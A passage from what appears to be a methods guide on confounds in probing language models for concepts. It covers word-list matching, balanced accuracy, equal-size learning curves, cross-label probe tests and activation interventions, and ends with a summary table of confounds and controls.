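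These figures are weak evidence of error rates on ordinary text. The passage has only 119 tokens, Latifi chose them to be difficult, and no significance tests are reported. The tools could also use the surrounding sentence, which a filter that receives only the word *Hope* cannot do.

Larger projects have similar errors. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) describes a method for training language models to predict groups of synonyms as well as individual tokens. Zheng and Shani used language models to propose synonyms and judge which fit each sentence, then combined the results into 9,061 groups.

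Zheng and Shani's October 2026 paper lists some known errors. For one model, *light* in "light water reactor" is still linked to a group about illumination, although it refers to ordinary rather than heavy water. *Matt*, a dull finish, is linked to carpets because its token is also the first token of *mattings*. A later check for such mistakes missed this one because *mat* was among the accepted synonyms and the carpet group contains *mats*. The same check can delete useful examples. The paper gives no overall error rate. It is not a probing study, but building a class list the same way would probably produce similar mistakes.

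### Matching the remaining words

Matching makes the class and the negative set alike in some property other than the concept. Suppose that 300 of the 400 cities have more than one token, compared with 20 of the 200 common nouns. A rule that labels every multi-token word a city would be right about 300 cities and 180 nouns, which is 80% of the 600 words. To match the two groups, the researcher keeps 100 single-token cities and 100 single-token nouns, along with 20 multi-token cities and the 20 multi-token nouns. The rule now scores 50%, but matching has removed 360 words from the list.

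The researcher also matches the two groups on frequency by sorting words into bands, such as 100 to 1,000 occurrences per billion words, and taking equal numbers from both groups in each band. For shared names, a plain count can mislead because it includes every meaning. *Austin* may be common as a string but less common as the name of the city, so counts of the city sense are better where they exist.

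To control for spelling, the negatives should include words with the same endings and capital letters as the class, such as *Brian* and *radish* when the class is languages. If a classifier trained on character n-grams still beats chance on held-out words, some spelling cue remains.

Matching words on more properties leaves fewer candidates. Zheng and Shani used only words that are single tokens, which removed 77% of their collected occurrences with the Llama tokenizer and 61% with Falcon3's. The same rule therefore produces different lists for different models. Their words were nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the rule would probably remove a larger share of names.

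Requirements can also conflict. Reblitz-Richardson required each pair of moral and immoral sentences to be similar in length, share at least 60% of their main words, and contain no strongly moral words such as *murder*. Meeting all three requirements took about five rounds of rewriting, because changing the moral meaning usually means changing several words.

Accuracy was much lower on the matched pairs than on an easier dataset with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A bag-of-words classifier fell from 86% to 63%, and average probe accuracy for a partly trained model fell from 96% to 77%. The lost shortcut can't explain the whole drop, because working out the motive for a lie is also harder than recognising *betrayed*.

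Matching the negatives too closely to the positives can remove part of the concept itself. If the negatives had to appear near *mayor*, *airport* and *suburb* as often as city names do, a low score would not show that the model lacked the concept of a city.

### Comparing classes at the same size

To compare languages with cities fairly, a researcher can draw a random set of cities as large as the set of languages and train both probes against the same negatives. The draw should be repeated many times, because a single set of 40 cities might happen to include unusually many famous ones. Mueller and colleagues used a simpler method, randomly removing examples from the larger class in each yes/no task until the two classes were equal in size. This sets the base rate at 50% in every task, but it doesn't show how the score depends on the number of training examples.

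A *learning curve* shows this by repeating the test at several training sizes. Here are invented balanced accuracies, averaged over many draws:

| Class words in training | Languages | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 74% |
| 16 | 83% | 80% |
| 32 | 89% | 86% |
| 320 | not available | 95% |

Cities lead by six points when all the training words are used, but languages lead whenever the two lists are the same size. The apparent advantage of cities comes from their longer list. The curve for languages is still rising at 32 words, so a longer list would probably raise their score above 89%.

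Every resample draws from the same 40 languages, so a narrow spread between draws doesn't mean that the result would hold for other languages. Classes of equal size can also differ in variety. For example, 32 European languages ending in *-ish* or *-ian* may contain less information than 32 cities from around the world.

### Testing a probe on other labels

Another check is to score a trained probe against labels for a different concept. A city probe that has nothing to do with people's names should score at chance on name labels. Mueller and colleagues ran this test in December 2025 with separate probes for each value of their four concepts, such as past tense or positive sentiment. The probes scored almost perfectly on their own labels and at chance on the labels of unrelated concepts. They scored below chance on other values of the same concept, as expected, because a sentence in the past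 tense is never in the present.

On the four-cell list, the test separates the two probes with 80% accuracy. If a yes from either city probe counts as a prediction that the word is a person's name, probe A is correct on 84 of 240 words (35%) and probe B on 120 (50%). Probe A's low score shows that it tends to reject people's names.

Chance is the right comparison only if the two labels are unrelated in the test data. On the full invented list, even a perfect city probe would predict which words are people's names with 41.8% accuracy, because most of the names there are not cities. The researcher should compare the probe's accuracy with that of the true city labels, not with 50%.

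A normal result can also hide a problem. Suppose a probe always classifies *Warsaw* and *basket* correctly but classifies any person's name at random. It accepts half of the people's names and half of the other words, so it scores 50% on the name labels and passes. Accuracy by cell would reveal the failure, because it would be 50% for both *Austin* and *Kevin*.

### What interventions can add

A researcher can also test whether the probe's direction affects the model's output by changing the activations along it, but this can't show that the direction represents only cities. In the earlier example, where the probe had a weight of 0.89 on a city feature and 0.45 on a name feature, moving the activations along the probe's direction changes both features, so an effect on the output could come from either.

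The side effects are therefore as important as the intended effect. Mueller and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the feature most closely associated with each concept, then increased that feature and measured the effect on every concept. Their score is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes to unrelated concepts, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data, although some individual features scored above 1.

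These figures look worse than they are because the denominator is the sum of seven to nine other values. At a ratio of 0.25, the typical side effect is roughly half as large as the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is about a seventh. Side effects of this size are still substantial for features that mostly appeared to represent one concept each. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between the features can't explain the side effects.

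A side effect doesn't prove that a probe relied on a confound, either, because later layers may connect two concepts that are separate at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Mueller and colleagues also measured the changes with probes on the final layer, so a confound in those probes would affect the result. They reduced this risk by training the final-layer probes on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated, which is another reason to fix the dataset first.

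Interventions and accuracy tests can also give different results for reasons unrelated to the word list. In Sakata and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B, interventions succeeded more often for locations, while accuracy on the main test was higher for organisations. In a small exploratory test on a larger OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson found that a moral probe did best in the middle of the network, while interventions had the largest effect at the first layer. That test didn't measure side effects on unrelated outputs, and the probe's best layer varied between runs, so it is weak evidence about where the model uses moral information.

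The table matches each confound to the control most likely to reveal it:

| Confound | Control that can detect it | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| A different dominant sense | The word in sentences that settle its meaning | Cues in the surrounding words |
| Names shared with people | Accuracy in four equal cells | Properties outside the cells, such as being any kind of place |
| Memorised words | Split by word, or the same word with both labels | Cues that several words share |
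| Spelling and token count | Matching, plus a character n-gram baseline | Properties that nobody matched |
| Word frequency | Matching within frequency bands | Differences between the frequency of a string and of one of its senses |
| Sentence templates | Held-out templates, paraphrases and invented names | Cues that recur in new sentences, such as *its* |
| Class size | Equal-size resampling and learning curves | Differences in variety, and the small number of distinct words |
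| Base rate | Balanced accuracy | Differences in how hard the negatives are |
| A correlated concept | The probe's score on that concept's labels | Concepts without labels, and errors that cancel out |
| A probe direction that mixes features | An intervention that also measures unrelated outputs | Whether side effects come from the direction or from later layers |
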